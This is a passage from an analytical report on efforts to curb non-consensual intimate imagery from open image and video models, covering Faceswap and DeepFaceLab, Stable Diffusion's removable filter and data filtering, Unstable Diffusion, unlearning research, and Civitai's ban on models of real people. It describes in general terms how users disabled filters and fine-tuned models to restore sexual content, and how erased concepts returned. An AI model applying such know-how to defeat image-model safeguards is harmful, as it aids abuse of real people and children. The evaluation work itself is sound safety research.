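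Under this wording, what a project's developers write and link to counts for more than what the software can do. Faceswap and DeepFaceLab both swap faces, but only DeepFaceLab's page directed people to a library of NCII. NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* (2024) lists DeepFaceLab among several repositories that GitHub removed after the rule came in. Faceswap was still on GitHub in early 2025, with new code added within the previous week. Its leaders had written rules years before GitHub's policy, partly to placate GitHub, and those rules kept the project within the policy when it arrived.

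The removal affected beginners' access to DeepFaceLab more than the software itself. Its developers had last changed the code in October 2023, and by July 2024 other users had created 10,383 forks of it, according to Ecosyste.ms. The official page disappeared, along with its links to MrDeepFakes. Because many tutorials pointed to that page, its loss could have deterred a good number of newcomers, but no one seems to have counted them.

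### How well the inevitability argument holds up

The Faceswap members were right that stopping their own work would not have eliminated deepfakes, because the original code had already spread. Similarly, people could keep using Roop, a tool that needs only one photo of the target, after its lead developer quit in 2023. He left after a colleague added what he called a "problematic video" to the project's documentation, and wrote that he had no wish to oversee software "with such ethical issues". He said the tool would remain usable but would get no more updates.

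DeepNude supports the argument less than it first appears to. Alberto told The Verge that someone else would soon have built the app if he had not, a remark that Techyes' *Deepnude shuts down deepfake nude ai app women* reproduces. He may have been right, since the app's core model adapted a method that Berkeley researchers had published. But many of the versions that circulated that summer descended from his program, so they aren't evidence that others would have invented it independently. Their spread does show that a developer has far more influence over a tool before releasing it than afterwards.

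Building a tool from scratch also takes more effort than most people will make. Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* (2020) reports an estimate by two researchers at the security firm FireEye that new software for synthetic media takes thousands of dollars and weeks of labour to develop. Free code on GitHub spares users most of that. Some people who could have published more code chose not to. Siwei Lyu, who studies how to detect fakes, told IEEE Spectrum that his group never publishes its code because "It's too dangerous".

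The Faceswap members' own remarks weaken the claim that their part made no difference. A moderator told Widder and colleagues that giving up the open licence would "kill the project", because fewer people would offer free help and ideas. If progress depended that much on volunteers, they would have slowed it by leaving. Several members accepted that restrictions could cause a delay but dismissed the delay as pointless. A delay of a year or two is worth having for someone whose classmate would have used the tool on them during that time.

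Another member argued that removal backfires, recalling that when GitHub took down a program used by music pirates, copies appeared everywhere. He probably meant youtube-dl, a video downloader that GitHub removed in October 2020 after a complaint from the record industry. GitHub soon restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. Youtube-dl was widely used and arguably lawful, so the outcry is weak evidence of what would happen to a tool that few people would publicly defend.

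### What would show that project rules reduced harm

Widder and colleagues write that Faceswap's informal controls were having clear effects, but their evidence is that users knew the rules and approved of them. Eleven interviews can't show whether anyone made fewer fakes. The rules did affect who got help on Faceswap's own forums, but the people turned away could have given up, worked it out alone or gone to MrDeepFakes.

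A researcher could start with those people, by checking whether the accounts that Faceswap's moderators banned soon appeared on other forums, and how many then posted fakes. Many would change their usernames, so the count would miss some. If the share of crash reports that revealed pornographic use fell after the moderators became stricter, that would be direct evidence about Faceswap's users, although the developers would need a way to count such reports without exposing anybody's private files.

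Even a large fall in NCII made with Faceswap would not show that harm fell overall, because people who wanted to make NCII had good reason to choose DeepFaceLab from the start. The two projects may have attracted different users. Researchers would need to measure the total across all tools and sites. They could look for a reduction after DeepFaceLab's removal in 2024 by comparing the number of first-time uploaders on MrDeepFakes and its rivals in the months before and after, to see whether it dropped by more than the existing trend would predict.

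## Stable Diffusion 1 and the removable filter, 2022 to 2024

Volunteers wrote most of the face-swap code and had little say over who used it. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, came from a start-up, Stability AI, which had lawyers and paid staff and could set the terms of release. Stability AI paid for the computing power, but its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, as leaders of the work. This arrangement caused trouble within two months, when Runway released a new version without Stability AI's agreement.

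### A licence and an output filter

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. At first people had to register and explain what they wanted the model for, but this made little difference. In an essay from that autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew report that someone had leaked the weights a few days before the release. A week after the release, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) described the crucial difference from DALL-E: "they released the whole thing".

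The company relied mainly on two safeguards. The first was the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use, change and share the model, for profit or not, but forbids certain harmful uses, such as exploiting children. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the licence too. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable once the weights are public.

The second was an output filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes it as a "Safety Classifier" included in the software by default, with settings that users could readily adjust. Users control a filter that runs on their own machines, so it restricts only those who want it. Some did, including companies building apps for the general public.

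Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, seems to have expected others to run the model without the filter. Before the release he told members of the company's Discord server that anyone who wanted to make sexual or offensive images should "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, quoted the message in a September 2022 letter to White House officials, which Vote Smart reproduces. She added that he then told users which graphics cards would work.

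DALL-E 2's users could not remove its safeguards, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew saw Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed to generate pornography with DALL-E 2 using prompts worded to get around the safeguards. Many of these people had lost their accounts.

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew still hold OpenAI partly responsible for what followed. OpenAI had published a paper showing that such a model was possible and describing much of the method, and Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main inspiration. The open release of Stable Diffusion came less than five months after OpenAI's paper. Keeping a model on a server prevents people from altering it, but doesn't stop a competitor from building a similar one and giving it away.

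### What users added

When Stable Diffusion came out, it was not especially convenient for making NCII. Kamachee and colleagues write that early misuse mostly involved celebrities, and that the larger change came from what other people built on the model. Programmers wrote interfaces that needed no coding and did not enforce the filter. Others fine-tuned the model on sexual images, which made it better at drawing them, and shared the results.

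DreamBooth, which teaches a diffusion model to draw a particular person or object from three to five photographs, widened the range of possible victims, because a few pictures from a school yearbook or a social media page were now enough. According to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, it quickly reached ordinary users. Programmers had an open version working with Stable Diffusion within 12 days, and over the next 25 days they cut its system requirements by 79%. By 8 October it ran in 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, when consumer cards typically had 6 to 12.

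Two engineers did most of this work on GitHub, one at Amazon's cloud business and the other in India. Neither was on the team that invented DreamBooth, and nothing suggests that either was interested in sexual images. People who want to put their dog into a painting need the same improvements as people who want to make NCII, so it is hard to slow the capability by pressuring only those who misuse it.

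Reports of abuse rose steeply over the next two years. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Some of these reports concerned things other than AI-made images, such as grooming guides, and part of the rise may reflect better reporting by companies. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, described a month's worth of AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of the more than 11,000 images criminal. None of these counts isolates the effect of Stable Diffusion, because reports rarely identify the model that produced an image.

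### The dispute over version 1.5

In her letter, Eshoo asked the White House to consider using export controls to restrict releases like Stable Diffusion. Governments normally use these controls for weapons and sensitive technology. She supported wider access to AI but compared such models to nuclear materials, which can produce energy or atrocities. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022) defended open release against her criticism.

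Stability AI had promised an improved version, 1.5, and by October users were complaining about the delay. Around 20 October 2022, Runway published 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, opened a public discussion titled *Report: Legal issue(s)*, where he flagged the model as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been "no breach of IP", since Runway and the Munich researchers had created the model, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI withdrew its request, apparently within about a day, and the model stayed up.

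The licence, which was meant to restrain misuse, may also have prevented Stability AI from withdrawing version 1.5. One user in the discussion pointed out that this version was a further-trained copy of earlier ones, whose licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to share both the model and anything derived from it. The text he quoted supports him, although no court considered the question.

Stability AI did not explain in the discussion why it had held back version 1.5. Several users, after reading an article about the company's position, blamed Eshoo's letter. If they were right, political pressure persuaded one developer to wait, and the delay ended when a partner with the same weights released them. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* describes how the two companies went from friends to foes.

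### What users wanted, and what critics replied

One user in the same discussion argued that it was too late for restrictions, because people had learned to turn off version 1.4's filter almost immediately. He predicted that people would refuse to upgrade if later versions were more restrictive, and said that restrictions would hurt artists who drew nudes as well as abusers. He wanted governments to prosecute misuse instead. His prediction about upgrades was soon put to the test when Stability AI released a second version, trained on filtered data, in November. Meyer (2022) reported that the choices behind it were already controversial.

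Another user asked whether Adobe should have to build a deepfake detector into Photoshop, which people had misused for years. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew distinguished the two tools, writing that "If Photoshop is like a musket, Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle." Photoshop takes skill and time for each picture, while a diffusion model takes seconds. They accepted that tools for making such images were probably inevitable, but argued that the tools need not have arrived so soon and that a delay would have given regulation and safety work more time to catch up.

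The best source on why people wanted unrestricted models is a set of interviews that Mink and colleagues held with 28 people in 2025. Sixteen of them made images with custom set-ups, typically an open model combined with adapters. One had spent months at a time searching for pictures that matched a particular sexual interest and could now make them without paying an artist. A disabled artist no longer depended on volunteers to carry out ideas about sexuality and disability. Another participant joined a group of gay men who had found that the available tools drew women's bodies well and men's badly.

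One participant also said privacy was the main concern for many of his friends, who ran models on their own hardware so that no company could see what they made. Others enjoyed the technical difficulty, and one admitted that he sometimes got so absorbed in a problem that he forgot why he had wanted the picture. Some saw getting around company restrictions as a protest against censorship. One shared guides to doing so and said helping people break the big companies' terms of service was among the things he enjoyed most.

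Participants were describing their own motives to strangers, so they had good reason to choose flattering ones. But most of these motives don't require a victim, and an output filter that blocks all nudity stops people who have them as much as it stops abusers. A narrower filter would have to recognize when a generated nude depicts an identifiable real person, and Mink and colleagues point out that no technical standard for this exists.

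The participants who had made NCII sounded much like the others. One noticed that nobody had published an adapter for a certain celebrity, so he made and posted one, which he described as a contribution to the community. Another accepted a commission to train a model on photographs of someone he did not know, and he never asked what his client did with the model. None said they had wanted to hurt anybody, and none talked about what it might be like for the person in the pictures.

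Other participants refused such work. One who had built an image tool said his users' most requested feature was a way to undress a person in an uploaded photo. He turned them down and did not allow photo uploads at all. His account shows that developers who had tried to build something else also faced demand for NCII.

Victims' advocates object most to the idea that the harm is minor or comes only from a few bad users. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew describe a journalist who received death threats after a fake sex video of her spread online. Her address was leaked, and she stopped writing for months. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), co-written by Rebecca Portnoff of the child-safety organization Thorn, calls the arrival of open diffusion models a "step-change" in the production of CSAM. Investigators may also have to spend time finding out whether the child in a realistic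 fake exists and is in danger.

### Unstable Diffusion

A group called Unstable Diffusion formed within months of the release to make AI pornography without the usual restrictions. Reddit soon banned the group's forum and several others for AI-generated pornography under its rule against non-consensual intimate media. The group had other places to meet, and in December 2022 it tried to raise money on Kickstarter to train its own models.

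On its campaign page, the group described a billion people creating art with nothing but their imagination and compared the technology to the printing press. It also promised a model that would "better handle human anatomy", according to CBR. The group asked for $25,000 and received pledges of $56,177 from 867 people. It presented itself as an ethical producer of pornography, according to GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*.

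Artists campaigned against it. Many were angry that the group would train on their work without permission, and some also raised concerns about NCII. In a post reproduced by Kotaku Australia, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen wrote that Kickstarter was funding a tool that could create "abusive content such as nonconsensual pornography". Kickstarter suspended the campaign before the end of the month. Its chief executive, Everette Taylor, said that such projects sometimes took the company into "really tricky and undefined areas", according to Game World Observer. The complaints about copyright and abuse arrived together, so it isn't clear how much either contributed to the decision.

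Kickstarter had not yet charged the backers, although several reports say it refunded them. In *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, darjr posted the notice he had received that his $30 pledge was cancelled and he would not be charged. Unstable Diffusion therefore received none of the pledged money. In a statement quoted by Kotaku, it said that it would not back down and that supporters could now contribute directly through its website.

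How much they contributed is uncertain. According to the blog of the software company PromptLayer, the group had collected about $26,000 through the payment company Stripe by mid-2023, on top of the roughly $2,500 a month it had been getting on the membership site Patreon in November 2022. No better source seems to confirm these numbers. If they are right, the group lost more than half of what its backers had pledged because of the ban, but still raised slightly more than its original goal.

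Kickstarter also uses Stripe, and its 2026 statement *An Apology* describes the difficulty of writing rules on mature content that would satisfy both Kickstarter and Stripe. The group may therefore have lost Kickstarter's platform but kept access to the same payment company. A refusal by Stripe would have been harder to get around, but the group would still have had Stable Diffusion, a free base model.

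### The images in the training data

Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images that the non-profit LAION had collected from the web. Developers had to download the images themselves. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the images were child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

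*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* describes Thiel's method. He first used PhotoDNA, a program that reduces a picture to a short numerical fingerprint. Investigators can compare this with the fingerprints of known abuse images without looking at the pictures. The fingerprint hardly changes if someone resizes the picture, so resized copies can still match. Thiel used a second kind of fingerprint to find exact copies. He then searched the dataset for pictures that closely resembled the matches, and used image classifiers to find more suspected abuse images.

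According to 404 Media (2024), he found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is fewer than one picture in a million, but probably an undercount, because fingerprints only match images investigators have already recorded.

Such a small share may not explain much of the model's ability to produce CSAM. Stable Diffusion had also learned from a lot of adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, and diffusion models can combine things they learned separately. But the discovery gave critics another reason to want the model withdrawn. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) argues that even harmless use of such a model revictimizes the children whose abuse it was trained on.

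Thiel wanted reputable hosts to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially copies without safeguards. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making the model disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet". LAION withdrew its dataset and published a cleaned one eight months later, in August 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained on Hugging Face during those eight months.

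### Removal and copies

That August, Hugging Face and Civitai received questions for the IEEE Spectrum article about why they still hosted version 1.5. It was then the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over six million downloads in the previous month. A Hugging Face spokesperson did not answer directly but recommended a safer model. Shortly afterwards, the page for version 1.5 disappeared.

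Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it, and called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that nobody was maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The writers believed their questions had prompted the removal, and the timing makes this plausible. Stability AI, which had once claimed version 1.5 as its property, now stressed that it had neither released nor maintained the model.

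Hugging Face could have acted earlier. Gorwa and Veale recount that in 2022 it blocked GPT-4chan, a text model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a hateful message board, although it had no content policy for such cases yet. Civitai kept version 1.5 online, along with hundreds of models derived from it. It told the writers that it did not know what the training data contained and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

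Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face itself. The uploader of the most popular mirror last changed its files on 7 September, little more than a week after the removal. Another mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is labelled as an archival copy. In 2025 a user called aki0327 asked for help in *License Agreement Error* because he could not download the original for use with DreamBooth. Someone told him that it had been deleted and named a mirror with the same content.

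The mirror's download figures give a rough idea of what the removal changed. Hugging Face showed 2.98 million downloads in January 2025, 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. A running total could not have fallen, so these must be counts for a recent period, probably the previous month, as with the six million for the original. If so, this leading copy was downloaded about 40% to 60% as often as the original had been.

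The removal explains at most part of the drop in monthly downloads. Version 1.5 was a 2022 model, and many users had moved to newer ones. Some had switched to other mirrors or to Civitai. The original six million downloads also included files that programs fetched automatically from Runway's page, so they did not represent six million people. Even so, two to four million downloads a month is a lot for a model that its publisher had withdrawn.

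## Stable Diffusion 2 and the effect of filtering the training data

People who were still downloading version 1.5 in 2024 had passed over a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released on 24 November 2022, about a month after the dispute over 1.5. This time the company removed sexual images from the training data. Very few people made sexual images with version 2, and Kamachee and colleagues call this a "notable empirical success story" for filtering. The filter probably had some effect, but users also disliked version 2 for other reasons and could keep using 1.5.

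### What Stability AI changed

Version 1's output filter was a separate part, and anyone who removed it had the full model. Filtering the training data leaves no such part to remove, because the model never learns to draw sexual images well. Users who want that ability must add it by fine-tuning or find a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, had built a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be "unsafe", from 0 to 1. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1, so the company left out any image the classifier rated as even slightly likely to be sexual. It then trained the new model from scratch on the rest.

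A cut-off that low also excludes innocent pictures. It doesn't necessarily shrink a dataset much. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that a cut-off of 0.2 kept over 90% of the images in one LAION subset. But Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

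Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child safety as the reason for the filtering, because a model may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes his message to users that an open model could not include both children and sexual content, "so get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw".

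Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the part that turns the user's words into numbers that guide the picture. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a switch to OpenCLIP, developed by LAION. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. Prompts that named a film star or a popular illustrator therefore worked less well, although Stability AI had not filtered out either group.

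### The users' reaction

Users complained within hours that the company had "nerfed", or deliberately weakened, the model. One said that removing sexual images was censorship and that the choice belonged to the end user. Others saw little to worry about, because version 1 still worked and anyone could train version 2 on the missing images. Mostaque made a similar point, comparing the model to a pizza base to which people could add their own toppings. He told The Decoder's readers, in effect, that he had started with the filtered model because adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. Unstable Diffusion, the group that later lost its Kickstarter campaign, was already planning to raise money for a model without restrictions.

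After two weeks, Stability AI partly gave way. On 7 December it released version 2.1, writing that it had "listened to our users and adjusted the filters". According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model's documentation, Stability AI raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 for the last 155,000 training steps, and so excluded only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly sexual.

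Version 2.1 did not win the community over. Kamachee and colleagues quote a later Reddit comment that version 2 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another post listed celebrities, artists and sexual images as things the model did badly.

### What the counts show

To measure the difference, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for material associated with each generation of Stable Diffusion. They compared the number of custom models that the site classed as sexual with the number of other custom models. They also added up the results of picture searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". SDXL, the third generation in their comparison, came out in July 2023.

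| | Sexual custom models | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Non-sexual models (implied) | Picture search hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 | over 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 | over 300,000 |

The picture counts are rough. Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, so the true totals for version 1 and probably SDXL are higher, and one picture may match more than one search word. Kamachee and colleagues could not ethically search for NCII, so they counted sexual content in general as a stand-in. Some of that content shows cartoon characters or invented people.

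They conclude that filtering the training data corresponded to much less sexual use, but allow that changes in the model's design or the community's tastes may have contributed. Their ratios suggest that these other factors mattered a great deal. The fourth column shows the implied number of non-sexual models, which is the number of sexual models divided by the ratio. People made about 80 times as many non-sexual models for version 1 as for version 2. If version 2 had attracted sexual models at version 1's rate of 0.49, it would have had about 460 of them instead of 186. The 200-fold gap in sexual models is therefore the product of a factor of about 80 for version 2's general unpopularity and a factor of about 2.5 for its lower ratio of sexual to non-sexual models.

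The filter may also have caused some of version 2's unpopularity. A third of version 1's custom models were sexual, and some users learned their skills in the adult groups. If those groups stayed with version 1, other users had a reason to stay too. The filter also made ordinary pictures of people worse. But the new text encoder annoyed users who had no interest in nudity, and adapters made for version 1 did not work with version 2, so anyone who switched had to give up a large library of them. The counts don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

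### Whether version 2 was hard to alter

Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still draw nudity. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from image models, used this version as its test case because a short, plain request for nudity "consistently" produced it. An inability to draw nudity therefore doesn't explain low use of version 2.1, which Kamachee and colleagues counted together with 2.0.

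Even version 2.0's stricter filter was only a partial safeguard. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) compared the filter with a method that steers version 1.4 away from inappropriate images during generation. Steering reduced such images more than the filter did, and combining the two worked best. However, the test covered several kinds of inappropriate image, while Stability AI had filtered only for sexual ones. Users who run a model at home can also switch off the steering.

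Hardly anyone needed to repair version 2, because version 1 was free, already on their disks and better at what they wanted. We therefore can't infer much from version 2's low use about how many people would have given up if they had no other model. To find that out, researchers would need a filtered model that was clearly better than any unfiltered one, so that people had a reason to repair it.

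### SDXL and the cost of filtering

SDXL was popular, and about two in five of its custom models on Civitai were sexual. Kamachee and colleagues infer from this that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images after the backlash. They may well be right, but the company did not describe in its technical report on SDXL how it handled such images, and *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers of image models usually disclose little about their data. The evidence that SDXL's filtering was looser is the heavy sexual use itself, so SDXL can't also serve as independent evidence that looser filtering leads to such use, and the only comparison left is between versions 1 and 2.

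If the inference is correct, filtering was commercially hard to sustain. Stability AI could control what went into a new model, but that model had to compete with the company's old one, which it could not withdraw. A company that filters while its rivals do not is in a similar position. A more accurate classifier might have helped, since much of the trouble came from losing ordinary pictures of people. Liability could also give companies more reason to filter. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" against it.

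### How well filtering survives fine-tuning

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on the other option in Mostaque's choice, which version 2 had not tested. This was to remove the children from the training data and keep the sexual images. They could not lawfully or ethically produce CSAM, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They trained small models from scratch on up to 34 million captioned pictures, with and without filtering. The best of more than 20 automated filtering methods detected 94% of the children.

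Human raters then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child with glasses. The researchers measured difficulty as the number of attempts someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 30%, for example, eight attempts give a 94% chance and nine give 96%, so nine are needed. The filtered models needed only 9 or 12 attempts, depending on the dataset, although the children in their pictures looked seven or eight years older than those from unfiltered models. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models, which took 16 minutes on one graphics card. Afterward, one model needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, the other needed one more, and the age gap shrank to about three years.

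A better filter would not have solved the problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model's training had ended. No prompt produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses, as requested.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". That is a fair conclusion about a determined person with some skill. But their substitute for CSAM, a cartoon animal in glasses, may be easier to learn than a realistic body, as they partly concede when they describe CSAM as more complex. Many people who misuse these tools would also never fine-tune a model themselves, though they don't have to if one person does it and uploads the result. How much filtering protects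 an open model therefore depends heavily on whether hosts such as Civitai agree to distribute versions that restore what was filtered out.

Filtering out more can also make a model worse at drawing other things. Creţu and colleagues found that removing children from the training data made it harder for one of their models to draw playgrounds, and some models drew mothers as older women. They also describe an earlier team that removed all people from the data and then could not get the model to draw any. That would prevent sexual deepfakes but make the model useless to most artists.

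### Unlearning

A developer can instead try to remove an ability from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. This avoids retraining the model from scratch, but the ability often comes back. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used a well-known method to erase Van Gogh's style from a model, then fine-tuned the model on imitations of his paintings. The style returned within 100 training steps. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that nudity can return even when users fine-tune a model on harmless pictures, so some users may restore it by accident.

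GIFT is Abdalla and colleagues' attempt at something more durable. It alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, the model trains normally on harmless pictures, to preserve its general ability. In the other, it works on the unwanted pictures and minimizes

L = L_max + β × L_noise

Here L_max is the negative of the model's usual training error, so reducing it makes the model worse at the unwanted pictures. A model that produces bad results can still hold information that would help it relearn. To address this, L_noise measures how far the model's internal signals for those pictures are from random noise, and reducing it scrambles the signals. The number β sets the weight of the scrambling.

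Abdalla and colleagues treated Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way and then fine-tuned it on pornography. After 2,500 steps, the longest test they showed, the model still produced noise or failed pictures, yet it could learn harmless subjects. This is a real improvement on earlier methods, but the test was small. It used 40 sexual pictures, divided between the defence and the attack, and ran for half as many steps as the 5,000 that Creţu and colleagues completed in 16 minutes on a different set-up. The protection against copying artists' styles had begun to weaken after about 600 steps. Abdalla and colleagues say the method does not guarantee full immunity. It also can't change the untreated copies of version 1.5 that people already have, so it could only help with new models.

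### Open video models

Developers had a new chance to use such safeguards before releasing video models, because the older image models did not make video well. People can animate an image model's output with extra tools, but Kamachee and colleagues say this is usually slower and looks worse than a modern video model. They identified ten families of open-weight video models, each with over 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face as of October 2025. They then counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, and on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

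A few model families accounted for most of the sexual material. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together made up 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums. On Civitai and the archive, Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual custom models, compared with 41% of the others. Wan was used for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the rest, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity.

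Unlike with Stable Diffusion 2, people may have wanted Wan enough to undo the effects of its filtering. Alibaba's technical report states that the company scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered it, but gives no cut-off or other details. The filter may have been so weak that the released model could already produce sexual videos, or it may have been strong and users trained the ability back in, as Creţu and colleagues' results suggest they could. These explanations would lead to opposite conclusions about whether stricter filtering is worth the trouble, and nobody outside Alibaba has published the information needed to choose between them. Kamachee and colleagues asked the company for details and received no answer.

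Most of the other developers disclosed even less. None of the ten families' English-language technical reports described unlearning, protection against tampering, a staged release, or testing what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it for sexual content. Only the report on Cosmos, one of the less popular families for sexual videos, described any testing for sexual content. Five of the ten licences, including Stable Video Diffusion's, prohibited NCII. Some developers may have taken precautions that they did not write about. Kamachee and colleagues contacted all ten, but only the CogVideoX team replied, saying it had done some filtering and testing, without specifying how.

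## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people

Users can retrain a base model to restore much of what its developer left out, but most would rather download a retrained model than make one. From November 2022, the main place to download them was Civitai, a site for sharing custom image models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that two years later the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not, largely because it needed a company to process its card payments.

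### Likeness models, Buzz and bounties

Civitai had always banned sexual pictures of real people, but it let users share models of real people that could produce such pictures. Hawkins and colleagues note that a model's page broke no rule as long as its sample pictures were not explicit. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) draws on two years of reporting for the news site 404 Media to explain how people used this gap. They downloaded a model of a person and another of a sexual act, combined the two on their own machines, and posted the resulting non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) elsewhere.

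By December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had counted over 34,000 models under the site's "Celebrity" tag. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 adapters with the site's "person of interest" flag, 15% of all its adapters, and identified 8,243 of the people depicted. Not all of these people were famous. Hawkins and colleagues found one person with a "Celebrity" model who had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had shared only one model, and one had shared 975.

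Users paid each other in Buzz, the site's currency, which they bought at 1,000 units to the dollar. They could spend it on tips, bounties or generating pictures on the site. To post a bounty, a user described the picture or model they wanted, added reference images and offered an amount of Buzz. Others competed to supply it, and the user rewarded one or more winners. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Users had awarded 84% of them, and about three in five asked for a LoRA adapter, which people can reuse long after the bounty closes.

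Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find requests that seemed to involve real people, then checked them by hand. They confirmed 323, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but requesters had good reason not to mention a sexual purpose. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the poster replied that the woman in the pictures was their wife. The site gave neither the other users nor the woman a way to confirm her consent. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests there when they wrote up their study.

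The payments were small. Sexual bounties paid $6.00 on average and others $5.30, so the 323 requests probably brought in less than $2,000 in total, not counting side payments that users arranged in the comments. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that tips on the "Celebrity" models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model. Few creators can have been doing it for the money. Civitai, however, was a business that sold Buzz and memberships by credit card.

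### The payment companies' demands

Payment companies were already pressuring Civitai in April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site responded by banning several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

These concessions didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor. On 20 May the site announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday, but the processor left a day early. Civitai wrote that some payment companies regard AI sites as high-risk, particularly those that allow user-made adult material. LA Weekly reported that the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content. Civitai urged users to stock up on Buzz before the deadline and promised to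 accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within about a week.

Civitai banned models of real people on 22 May. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" that the site had to meet within the week. Civitai also cited new laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. It said it might allow likeness models again if it could develop a way to verify consent.

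The laws and the payment partners both put pressure on Civitai, but the partners' deadline better explains why it acted so quickly. Their demands also explain why Civitai gave up likeness models but kept most of its adult content, even though its old processor had left over adult content in general. The prospective partners would not continue talks unless Civitai removed the likeness models.

Card payments returned in October, when Civitai (2025) turned a version of its site without adult content into a separate platform and left the adult material on the original one. In a later post, Civitai said the new platform's card processor was Stripe, which Kickstarter also uses, and credited the deal to its improved moderation. Payment companies had persuaded Civitai to drop likeness models, but it could still host pornography on one platform while accepting cards on the other.

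### Where the models went

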